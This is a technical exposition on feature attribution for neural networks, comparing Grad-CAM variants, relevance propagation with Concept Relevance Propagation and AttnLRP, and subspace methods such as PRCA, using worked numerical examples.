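Many classifiers, including the widely used ResNets, average each of the last layer's channels over its $Z$ positions and then apply one linear layer. The logit is then a bias plus a weighted sum of the channels' mean activations:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \Big( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The gradient of this logit is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position of channel $k$, so averaging over positions does not change it. Summing $C^k$ over all positions gives $w^c_k$ times the channel's mean activation, which is what the channel adds to the logit. A channel with a weight of 3 and a mean activation of 2 has a share of 6, and the shares sum to the logit minus the bias. Selvaraju and colleagues use this case to show that Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that plots $\sum_k w^c_k A^k$ and in this case differs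 from Grad-CAM only by the factor $Z$.

The equality fails if the gradient varies across positions. Suppose a network has a separate weight for every position, and one channel has these activations and weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel adds 8 to the logit, all from the top-left corner. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1, so the channel's map equals $A$, with a total of 4. Half of that total lies in the bottom-right corner, which has no effect on the logit. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies activations by gradients at each position before summing the channels. Here it gives 8 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere. For any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, the HiResCAM map sums to the logit minus the bias.

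Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which can discard most of the gradient. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) arranges a layer's gradients in a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel, so averaging replaces every value in a column with the column's mean. The paper proves that the averaged matrix can't capture more of the original than the best single spatial pattern does. On real images, that best pattern captured 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), so averaging missed at least 65%.

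If several nonlinear layers follow the chosen one, the position-by-position products don't add up to the score either. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, traces the gap in ReLU networks to the bias parameters of the later layers. In a ResNet-50 with a logit of 18.3 for "gazelle", the products had a negative total in many layers. Retraining the network without biases made every layer's total equal the new logit of 20.2. The saliency maps improved little, so Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. That may be true of a map that only has to show where the evidence is, but feature shares have to add up to the score, and products with a negative total don't.

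The target must also be a logit. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability $p^c$ is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. Writing $E_k$ for the map of class $k$'s logit before the ReLU, it is

$$p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k (E_c - E_k)$$

The same identity holds for each channel separately. Every term contains the probability of another class, so all the shares shrink towards zero when the network gives one class a probability close to 1. In Cai's example, a photograph of an axolotl, ResNet-18's probability exceeded $1 - 10^{-15}$ and the map for the probability failed to highlight the animal.

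### Keeping the signs

Grad-CAM's final ReLU applies to the sum of the channel maps, and it has a different effect if someone applies it to each map first. Take two channels with weights of 1 and −1:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Top left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, weighted | 4 | 0 | 4 |
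| Channel 2, weighted | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Sum of the signed maps | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (ReLU after summing) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU on each map, then sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Applying the ReLU to each channel map deletes channel 2 entirely, including the part that cancelled half of channel 1's contribution in the top-left corner. The remaining map no longer matches Grad-CAM's. It is better to keep the signed maps and apply a ReLU only to their sum, if at all, because even that final ReLU removes the evidence against the class in the bottom-right corner.

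Cai also argues for applying the ReLU after the sum. Some variants of Grad-CAM apply it earlier, to the gradients or to individual products. Cai shows that these variants can highlight a cat and a dog when the target is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that was the network's least likely class for the photograph.

Software usually rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which makes a channel with a tiny share look as important as the largest one and shows negative values only as dark areas. To keep signs and relative sizes visible, all the channel maps should share one colour scale centred on zero.

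### Where a channel fired and what made it fire

The channel maps are coarse. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each with only 7 by 7 cells. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map smooths the edges between cells without adding detail.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to occupy about four cells for a map to locate it reliably. On a 7 by 7 grid, an object that covers 2% of the image occupies only one. Earlier layers have finer grids, and in their tests adding one of these layers helped with small objects. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps become much less specific to the class in earlier layers, and the shares there usually don't add up to the logit.

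$C^k$ is the channel's activation map multiplied by a constant, so even a finer grid would not make it a conductance map. The unit at each position takes its input from a region of the image that is usually much larger than its cell, and the map doesn't show which pixels in that region activated it. If a channel for dog heads fires at a cell over the neck, the map is bright at the neck, even though pixels in the ears and snout may have activated the channel. Finding those pixels requires a further backward pass from the channel to the image.

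### Merging channels with Decom-CAM

A layer with 2,048 channels produces 2,048 maps, many of them similar. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Decom-CAM*, merge them into a few components with singular value decomposition, a standard way of rewriting a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) revised the method in *DecomCAM*. The revised version has seven steps:

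1. Multiply each channel by its Grad-CAM weight to get $C^k$. (The 2023 version multiplies by the gradient at each position instead.)
2. Keep the channels with the highest weights, by default 100.
3. Flatten each remaining map into a row and stack the rows into a matrix $S$.
4. Decompose the matrix as $S = U \Sigma V^\top$. Each column $u_q$ of $U$ is a mixture of channels, and the matching column of $V$ is the spatial pattern that goes with it.
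5. Keep the largest patterns, by default 10, and compute their component maps $F_q = u_q^\top S$.
6. Rescale each component map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image.
7. To get one overall saliency map, blur the photograph except where a component is bright and measure how far the class score rises above its value for the fully blurred photograph. Convert these increases into weights with a softmax and add up the component maps.

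The components could provide an exact split of Grad-CAM. If no channels or patterns are dropped, the map before the ReLU equals

$$\sum_k C^k = \sum_q \Big( \sum_k u_{kq} \Big) F_q$$

so each component map needs only to be multiplied by the sum of its channel weights. Yang and colleagues don't use these factors, and the rescaling and blurring steps replace them with others. Their published component maps therefore don't add up to Grad-CAM's map. Selecting the channels with the highest weights also tends to remove evidence against the class at the start.

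For the example in the table above, the largest component combines the weighted maps of channels 1 and 2 in the proportions 0.85 and −0.53. Its map is 4.45 in the top-left corner and 1.05 in the bottom-right, so it is positive in the bottom-right corner even though the signed sum there is −2. After multiplication by $0.85 - 0.53 = 0.32$, it contributes 1.45 and 0.34 to the two corners. The other component contributes 0.55 and −2.34, which brings the totals to the signed sum's 2 and −2. Singular value decomposition orders patterns by the size of their values, so the largest component need not contribute the most to the score.

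The decomposition also does not determine the sign of each component. Negating both $u_q$ and its spatial pattern leaves the matrix $S$ unchanged but negates the map, so its bright and dark areas are swapped after rescaling. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues decomposed gradients, their software returned the opposite sign to the average gradient on every brain scan and on 90.7% of ordinary photographs. Multiplying the map by the sum of the channel weights solves this problem, because the sum changes sign with the map.

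The reported results mostly concern the overall saliency map. On the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the map's brightest pixel fell inside the right object 86.86% of the time, compared with 82.85% for Grad-CAM. When Yang and colleagues revealed pixels in order of importance, the method scored 52.67 and Grad-CAM scored 47.56, where higher is better. When they deleted pixels instead, the two methods scored almost the same (12.87 and 12.80, where lower is better). The method improved most on drawing boxes around objects, scoring 57.01% against 32.61% on a larger version of CLIP. They kept only one component for that test, so the result is evidence that the method removes noise but not that it separates features.

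They tested the components themselves on photographs with labelled object parts. The largest component located at least one part in 67.17% of cases under a strict criterion. It did so in every case under a looser criterion, which only required its brightest pixel to fall inside a part. Locating any labelled part counted as a success, so these figures don't show that a component corresponds to one particular part. The maps became noisier from the third component on.

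Another limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compute the components separately for each image. The largest component may correspond to a wing in one photograph and a tail in the next, so it can't be interpreted once and reused, unlike a channel or a subspace learned from many images.

### Splitting a class over named concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start with names and look for matching directions in the network. For each of 660 labelled objects and parts, they train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the channels' activations at a single position. The classifier's weights, once standardised, give the concept a direction $q_i$, which is a particular mixture of channels. They then write the weights of a class as a sum of such directions and a residual:

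$$w^c = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

The procedure adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual while keeping every coefficient $s_i$ positive. In a network with average pooling and a linear last layer, the logit splits in the same way. If $a$ is the vector of the channels' mean activations, concept $i$ contributes $s_i q_i^\top a$ and the residual contributes $r^\top a$. Using the activations at each position instead of their means gives a heatmap for each concept and one for the residual, and these heatmaps add up to the CAM map.

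The channel split is the special case in which each direction is a single channel. It leaves no residual, but its channels may not match any named concept. Zhou and colleagues split Grad-CAM in other networks by replacing the class weights with the averaged gradients. These gradients differ between images, so each image gets its own set of concepts.

For a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", the method attributed 21% of the score to "hedge", 8% to "palm", 7% to "tail" and smaller amounts to four other concepts. The residual, the part the named concepts did not explain, was 46% for this photograph and averaged 65.9% over a ResNet-50's scene classifications.

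The named part also needs careful interpretation. The concept directions overlap, so the coefficient of "sofa" can depend on whether "armchair" is also in the dictionary. In one example, "airplane" contributed to VGG-16's prediction of "crosswalk", and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. But "airplane" may also have been only the closest available label for something missing from the dictionary. Human raters found these explanations more reasonable on average than CAM, Grad-CAM or a list of labelled channels, but their ratings measure how plausible an explanation looks, not whether it is correct.

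### Integrated and Shapley weights

Grad-CAM's channel weights use the gradient at the photograph itself, so they can miss a channel's contribution where the output has levelled off. In the earlier example, where a unit's activation $A$ rises from 0 to 2 and the output is $\min(A, 1)$, the gradient at $A = 2$ is zero, so Grad-CAM assigns the unit a contribution of zero.

*RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) compares two remedies. One, an existing method called Integrated Grad-CAM, averages Grad-CAM maps over the images between the baseline and the photograph, and replaces each activation with its change from the baseline. In the example, it gives the unit 0.25, which is no longer zero but still too small. It also applies a ReLU at every step, so its signed channel terms don't add up to its map.

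RSI-Grad-CAM, their own method, replaces the averaged gradient with an integral over the change in activation:

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, \frac{dA^k_{ij}}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

This is the channel's total conductance divided by the number of positions. The weights of all channels, multiplied by $Z$, therefore add up to the whole change in the output. But the method then multiplies each weight by the channel's activations, as Grad-CAM does, which counts the activation twice. In the example, the weight is correctly 1, but the map's value is $1 \times 2 = 2$.

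Dividing each weight by the channel's mean activation, if that is not zero, corrects the map's total. An earlier variant, XGrad-CAM, does this with ordinary gradients. Plotting each position's own integral also corrects the total, and shows each unit's conductance on the layer's grid.

Lucas and colleagues found that, on the classifier VGG-19, Grad-CAM's heatmaps could be too faint to see when the predicted probability was close to 100%, while their own heatmaps remained visible. They explained probabilities rather than logits, so switching to logits might have solved part of the problem. Their implementation also keeps only units with positive activations and positive integrals, which sharpens the maps but means that even the weights no longer satisfy completeness.

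Another approach scores each channel by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A channel's Shapley value is the change in the network's score when that channel is added to those already present, averaged over every order of adding the channels. Suppose either of two channels alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1. Removing just one leaves the score at 1, so ablation assigns each channel 0, while the Shapley value assigns each one half. The Shapley values of all channels always add up to the difference between the score with every channel and the score with none.

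Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, propose these values as the channel weights. Calculating them exactly for 512 channels would involve $2^{512}$ combinations, so their method, LIFT-CAM, estimates them with DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input and needs only one backward pass, but its accuracy limits the accuracy of the estimates. The weights can serve as feature shares, but the maps have the same problem as in RSI-Grad-CAM, because LIFT-CAM multiplies the weights by the activations again.

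Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, divides the score among positions instead of channels. Cai shows that HiResCAM gives the positions' Shapley values if the score is a linear function of the activations, and adds a correction for curvature that extends this result to quadratic functions. In a ReLU network, a logit is piecewise linear, so the correction is zero almost everywhere. The correction has an effect in Cai's experiments because the target there also includes the logarithm of the class's probability. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM on a combined measure of heatmap quality (78.77 versus 78.64).

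## Splitting relevance by filtering the backward pass

A Grad-CAM channel map shows where a channel fired but not which pixels made it fire. Layer-wise relevance propagation continues from the channels back to the pixels and assigns a relevance to every neuron along the way. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the resulting maps by letting relevance continue through one channel and blocking it in all the others.

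### Blocking all channels but one

The basic rule gives input $i$ the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of neuron $j$'s relevance, which is the fraction of $j$'s total input that came from $i$. In the earlier network, the pixels are $x = (1, 2, 1)$, the features are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 4$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3) = 3$, and the output is $y = h_1 - h_2 = 1$. The output's relevance of 1 splits into 4 for $h_1$ and −3 for $h_2$. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ each supplied half of $h_1$, so each receives 2. Pixels $x_2$ and $x_3$ supplied two thirds and one third of $h_2$, so they receive −2 and −1. Adding up the relevance at each pixel gives the ordinary map, $(2, 0, -1)$.

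Now set the relevance of $h_2$ to zero just before the last step. The pixels then receive $(2, 2, 0)$, which is the component map of $h_1$. Setting the relevance of $h_1$ to zero instead gives $(0, -2, -1)$. These are the two rows of the earlier table, and the only addition to the basic rule is a mask $m_j$, which is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest of the layer:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j$$

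In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps the chosen channel at every position. Choosing a target class already works the same way, because relevance starts at that class's output and all other classes start at zero.

For a photograph, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the activations.
2. Start with the target's logit as the relevance and pass it back to the chosen layer.
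3. Sum each channel's relevance over all positions, and rank the channels.
4. For each channel of interest, set the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero and continue the backward pass to the pixels.
5. Sum each of the resulting maps over all pixels to get the feature share.

If the rules conserve relevance exactly, the sum in step 5 equals the channel's relevance in step 3. Any difference is relevance that the lower layers absorbed.

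Each map takes one backward pass, while a conductance map with 50 steps along the path takes 50. Software can also run many masks together as a batch. Achtibat and colleagues computed the maps of all 512 channels in a layer of VGG-16 in 8 to 12 seconds, depending on the graphics card. Ranking the channels and computing maps for only the top few took less than a second.

Most channels matter little for any one image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, averaged over 250 images, the 58 most relevant channels held 85% of the positive relevance and the top 100 held 95%. About 300 of the 512 channels did not contribute to the prediction. Accounting for 95% of the positive relevance would still require looking at a hundred maps.

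For the photograph of the Northern Flicker, the component maps showed some of what the ordinary heatmap left out. A channel that responds to red spots had high relevance at the head and some relevance in a red stripe among the tail feathers, which is evidence that the network used colour. The most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's body, although the heatmap mainly marked the head.

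The brightest region of a map may not correspond to the channel with the most relevance. In the ordinary map for a photograph of a dog, the eye stands out, but the "fur" channel has a larger share of the relevance than the "eye" channel. The eye's relevance falls on a few pixels, which makes them bright, while the fur's is spread thinly over the whole coat.

A channel's relevance can also be summed over only part of the image. In a picture that VGG-16 classified as "tabby cat", the ordinary map had some relevance on flowers at the bottom. The most relevant channel in that region, which responds to flowerpots, held 6.1% of the region's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues also draw "concept atlases", which colour each region of an image according to its most relevant channel. These are easy to read, but the channel that determines a region's colour may account for only a small part of the relevance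 there, as in the flower region.

### When the component maps add up

CRP is one case of the two-step scheme from Chormai and colleagues. The scheme first attributes the output to the features, then attributes each feature's score $R_k$ to the pixels. It also works with other attribution methods, but the method determines whether the scores $R_{pk}$ add up to the output and whether the component maps add up to the ordinary map at each pixel. A method can have one of these properties without the other.

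With relevance propagation, the component maps add up to the ordinary map. For a given image, the propagation rules are linear in the relevance, so sending each channel's relevance back separately and adding the results gives the same map as sending it all back at once. In a network with shortcuts around some layers, the mask should be applied at a point where the shortcut has rejoined the main path.

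But the total can be less than the output because of biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and its bias contributes 1, a quarter of its relevance goes to the bias and never reaches a pixel. The component maps still add up to the ordinary map, but neither they nor the ordinary map include the relevance that went to biases.

The simpler method Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel by its gradient. In a ReLU network, the target's gradient with respect to a feature stays constant under small changes to the image, so the second step reduces to one term of the chain rule:

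$$R_{pk} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_p}\, x_p$$

These terms also add up to the ordinary map. Their total equals the network's output if, for both the part of the network below the features and the part above, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU networks without biases have this property.

Integrated Gradients is harder to split because $R_k$ is already an integral. Attributing it to the pixels puts one integral inside another, and 50 steps for each would require 2,500 gradient evaluations. Chormai and colleagues therefore replace $R_k$ with the feature's activation times a constant, chosen so that the product equals $R_k$ for the given image. If both parts of the network return zero for an input of zero, the total attribution still equals the network's output. However, the component maps generally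 no longer add up to the ordinary Integrated Gradients map.

A small network shows why. Let $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1)$ and $y = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, with both pixels at 1 and a black baseline. As the image brightens, $h_1$ rises from the start, but $h_2$ stays at 0 until half brightness. The output reaches its maximum at two-thirds brightness, when $h_1$ has contributed $\frac{2}{3}$ and $h_2$ $\frac{1}{3}$. The two-step version moves both features along a straight line from 0 to 1, so they rise together and each contributes $\frac{1}{2}$.

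| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sum of the two-step component maps | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Conductance avoids the mismatch because it follows the same path through the image for both steps. The two-step scheme has the same problem with Shapley values, for which Chormai and colleagues use the same kind of replacement. With either method, it is worth comparing the sum of the component maps with the ordinary map, because a large difference means that the components are parts of a different explanation.

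### Conditions in several layers

CRP can mask more than one layer in the same backward pass. Keeping several channels in one layer works like a logical "or", because relevance may pass through any of them. Masking different layers works like an "and", because relevance must pass through a kept channel in each masked layer.

For example, suppose we add two features, $g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + 2h_2) = 10$ and $g_2 = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2) = 11$, between $h_1$, $h_2$ and the output of the small network. The output is now $y = g_1 + g_2 = 21$. The relevance of $h_1$ is now 12, of which 4 came through $g_1$ and 8 through $g_2$.

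| Relevance must pass through | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| $g_1$ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| $g_1$ and $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $g_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The last two rows split the share of $g_1$ among the lower features it depends on. Achtibat and colleagues draw such breakdowns as concept composition graphs, with channels as nodes and the relevance flowing between them as edges. They calculate the strength of an edge from channel $j$ to channel $i$ in the layer below by summing the relevance that passes between the two channels over all pairs of positions.

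Their main example is a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, perched on a branch. They looked at example images for channel 102, one of the relevant channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and labelled it "animal on branch". Its relevance flowed to channels for the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and to channels for the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". So for this photograph, channel 102 combined evidence of a horizontal branch and of feathers. A similar graph for a leopard photograph showed that a channel labelled "animal in dry grassland" depended mostly on vegetation, but also on the leopard's spots.

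A graph with more than two layers requires several backward passes. A single pass with a mask on channel 102 gives the correct relevance for every channel further down, but two layers down it adds together the relevance from all routes. Finding how much of a lower channel's relevance arrived through "wood (horizontal)", for example, takes another pass with masks on both channel 102 and the wood channel. This graph shows two channels per layer, so its lowest edges require two such passes, one for each channel in the middle layer.

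The graph describes the prediction for one image, and another image could activate channel 102 through different lower channels. It also shows only the two most relevant channels at each branching, so it is not a complete definition of "animal on branch".

### Choosing rules instead of a baseline

Relevance propagation needs no baseline image, but the user has to choose a propagation rule for each layer, and this choice can change the shares considerably. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and two inputs that contributed 4 and −3, for a total of 1. The basic rule divides by this total, so it gives the inputs 12 and −9. If the second input had contributed −3.9 instead, the total would be 0.1 and the inputs would get 120 and −117.

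Chormai and colleagues list several rules that address this problem. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The gamma rule increases all positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance:

| Rule | Input that contributed 4 | Input that contributed −3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 12 | −9 | 3 |
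| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.8 | −1.8 | 3 |

In practice $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, so it absorbs little relevance. The gamma rule conserves the total here, but it shrinks the evidence against the class, and a very large $\gamma$ would remove that evidence almost entirely. A small negative share may therefore come from the rule rather than the network. The gamma rule in this form also requires non-negative inputs and an activation function like ReLU.

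A separate rule applies to the pixels and uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Unlike Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, it can give relevance to a perfectly black pixel.

The main argument for such rules is that they reduce noise. In networks with many layers, the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring inputs. Averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, smooths out some of this, but Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that it was not enough for large transformers. The noise was much worse in vision transformers than in language models, where it was not visible, so they used the gamma rule only for vision transformers.

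The theory behind the rules gives little guidance on which to choose. Their usual justification, Deep Taylor Decomposition, makes a linear approximation of each layer around a reference point and passes relevance back according to the terms of that approximation. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the reference points don't shift with small changes in a layer's input, the method reduces to a form of Gradient × Input. If they do shift, a suitable choice of points can produce any map. The choice of rules therefore has to be based on tests such as patch-flipping, which Chormai and colleagues used to select their attribution methods.

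Sixt and Landgraf also discuss an earlier finding that is more worrying for a split. Under some rules, the map stays the same when the experimenter randomises the last layer's weights or chooses another class. These rules multiply the relevance by a matrix of positive numbers at each layer, and the product of many such matrices soon turns any starting relevance into nearly the same pattern. If the layers below the mask behave like this, the component maps of different channels will also look alike. Convolutional layers limit the effect because each neuron receives input from only part of the image. The flicker's channels did mark different parts of the bird. Experimenters can check for the problem by comparing the maps of several channels that fire at the same position. If the maps are nearly identical, little can be learned from their fine detail about how the channels differ.

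Relevance propagation also depends more on the architecture, because it needs a suitable rule for every operation, whereas Integrated Gradients works on any network with gradients. Chormai and colleagues had to work out a new set of rules to apply relevance propagation to NFNets, a more recent family of image classifiers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by running relevance propagation on the graph of operations that deep learning software already records to compute gradients. A program can then apply rules operation by operation, without a separate implementation for each architecture.

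### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the basic rule doesn't cover. A transformer represents each piece of its input, such as a word or an image patch, as a vector called a token. Its attention layers compute

$$O = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\, V$$

where the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are all computed from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax produces attention weights, which determine how much of each token's value goes into the output. The basic rule assumes that a layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, but here the network multiplies activations by each other.

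*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues) identified attention and the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector, as the main reasons gradients are unreliable in transformers. They treat the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so relevance flows back only through the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out the rules for the MLP blocks, the ordinary neuron layers between the attention layers. That is a serious gap for anyone splitting a prediction by MLP neurons.

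The AttnLRP rules cover all of these operations:

| Operation | How relevance passes back |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule, or gamma rule in vision transformers |
| Activation function | Unchanged |
| Normalisation | Unchanged |
| Product of two activations | Half to each factor |
| Softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$ | $R_i = x_i \big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\big)$, where $R'$ is the relevance of the outputs |

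The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, if the inputs 2 and 1 produce outputs of 0.73 and 0.27, and those outputs have relevances of 3 and 0, the inputs receive 1.61 and −0.81, which total about 0.81 instead of 3. The rule assigns the rest to a hidden bias, because a softmax with $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each even when all the inputs are zero. Earlier rules that forced conservation here could become numerically unstable. Because the rule is linear in the relevance, the component maps still add up to the ordinary map, but feature shares in lower layers need not add up to the target.

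A program can apply all these rules in one backward pass by changing how it computes the gradient at certain operations and multiplying the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this version to estimate how strongly each input influences a forecasting model. The same pass also computes the relevance of hidden neurons. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues used it on the prompt "Ice bears live in the" to find a neuron linked to cold places. When they switched that neuron off and activated another, the model's answer changed from "Arctic" to "Desert".

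A weakness of the rule for products is that its split of the relevance depends on which factors the network multiplies first. If a network computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, then $c$ receives half the relevance and $a$ and $b$ receive a quarter each, but if it computes $a(bc)$, then $a$ receives half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that the AttnLRP rules for products violate implementation invariance, and confirms this in linear attention layers. These layers have no softmax, so a program can multiply the queries and keys first or the keys and values first.

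Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier relevance methods for transformers break conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of the tokens. Their method attributes relevance to positions as well.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* also revisits sending relevance only through the values. This brought the scores closer to the effect of removing one input at a time, so the more complete softmax rule is not necessarily more accurate. But the queries and keys then receive no relevance, so a feature-level split gives a share of zero to any feature that only affects which tokens the model attends to.

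## Learning which groups of features carry the attribution

Relevance propagation divides the class score among a layer's channels, but a network may also represent a feature as a mixture of channels. Such a mixture is a direction in the layer's activation space, and dividing the score among these directions gives different shares than dividing it among the channels.

If a layer has two neurons with activations $a = (3, 1)$, and the target responds to them at the rates $c = (2, -1)$, the neurons' shares are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, changes the activations to $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$, the rates to $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$, and the shares to 2 and 3.

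| Axes | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | 2 and 3 | 5 |

Both splits are complete, but part of the layer counts against the class only in the split that uses the neurons as axes. The neurons could be considered the natural axes because the ReLU acts on each one separately. But Chormai and colleagues point to earlier work that recovered meaningful concepts as linear combinations of activations. They therefore learn the axes from data, choosing them by how much of the score passes through them.

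### The share of a subspace

Their method adds a "virtual layer" that rotates the activations onto new axes and back again, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix $U$, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. They divide the columns into blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$. Each block spans a subspace, a set of directions that together count as one feature, and the activations are the sum of their parts in all the subspaces:

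$$a = \sum_k U_k U_k^\top a$$

Relevance propagation supplies each neuron's relevance $R_j$. Dividing it by the neuron's activation gives the response $c_j = R_j / a_j$, which is set to zero for inactive neurons. The basic propagation rule then gives subspace $k$ the share

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

For a subspace with a single direction, the share is the activation along that direction times the response along it, as in the example. A direction that doesn't affect the target gets a share of zero, even if it is strongly active. The shares of all subspaces sum to $a^\top c$, the layer's total relevance, because the matrices $U_k U_k^\top$ sum to the identity matrix.

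Rotating the axes within a subspace doesn't change the subspace's share of the attribution. If the two neurons in the example form one subspace, its share is 5 for any choice of axes. The analyst therefore has to choose the subspaces but not the axes inside them.

In a convolutional layer, $a$ holds the activations of all channels at one position. The same matrix applies at every position, and a subspace's share for the whole image is the sum of its shares at all positions. The component maps come from CRP's masked backward pass, except that the mask keeps one subspace instead of one channel.

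The formula also works with other attribution methods, and only the response vector $c$ changes. For Gradient × Input, $c$ is the gradient. For Integrated Gradients, $c$ is the average gradient along a straight line from zero activations to the actual ones, so the shares are not conductances.

The directions must be perpendicular for this formula to add up. Suppose the two features are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which overlap. The activation $(3, 1)$ is $2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (1, 1)$, and the target responds to the two features at rates of 2 and 1, so their shares are 4 and 1. The share of $(1, 0)$ was 6 when the other feature was perpendicular to it, so when features overlap, a feature's share depends on which other features are in the set.

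It also depends on how one measures a feature's activation. Chormai and colleagues had to adapt their formula to the overlapping concept directions of Zhou and colleagues, and measured each activation by its dot product with the feature's direction. In the example, their version gives shares of 9 and −4, which also sum to 5.

One objection to requiring perpendicular subspaces is that real features may well overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same objection to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. But the requirement also means that each subspace's share of the attribution doesn't depend on how the analyst divides up the rest of the layer.

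### PRCA: the directions with the largest share

Chormai and colleagues call their first method principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). It looks for the $d$ perpendicular directions that together have the largest average share over a set of images:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The solution is the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix

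$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[a c^\top + c a^\top\big]$$

An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Half the eigenvalue is that direction's average share of the attribution. If the response $c$ equals the activation $a$, the method reduces to PCA without the usual mean subtraction.

For the two-neuron example, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

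and its eigenvalues are 12.07 and −2.07. The first component therefore has a share of about 6.04 and the remainder has −1.04. The component's direction lies exactly halfway between the directions of the activation and the response. PCA would choose the direction of the activation itself, which has a share of 5 and leaves 0.

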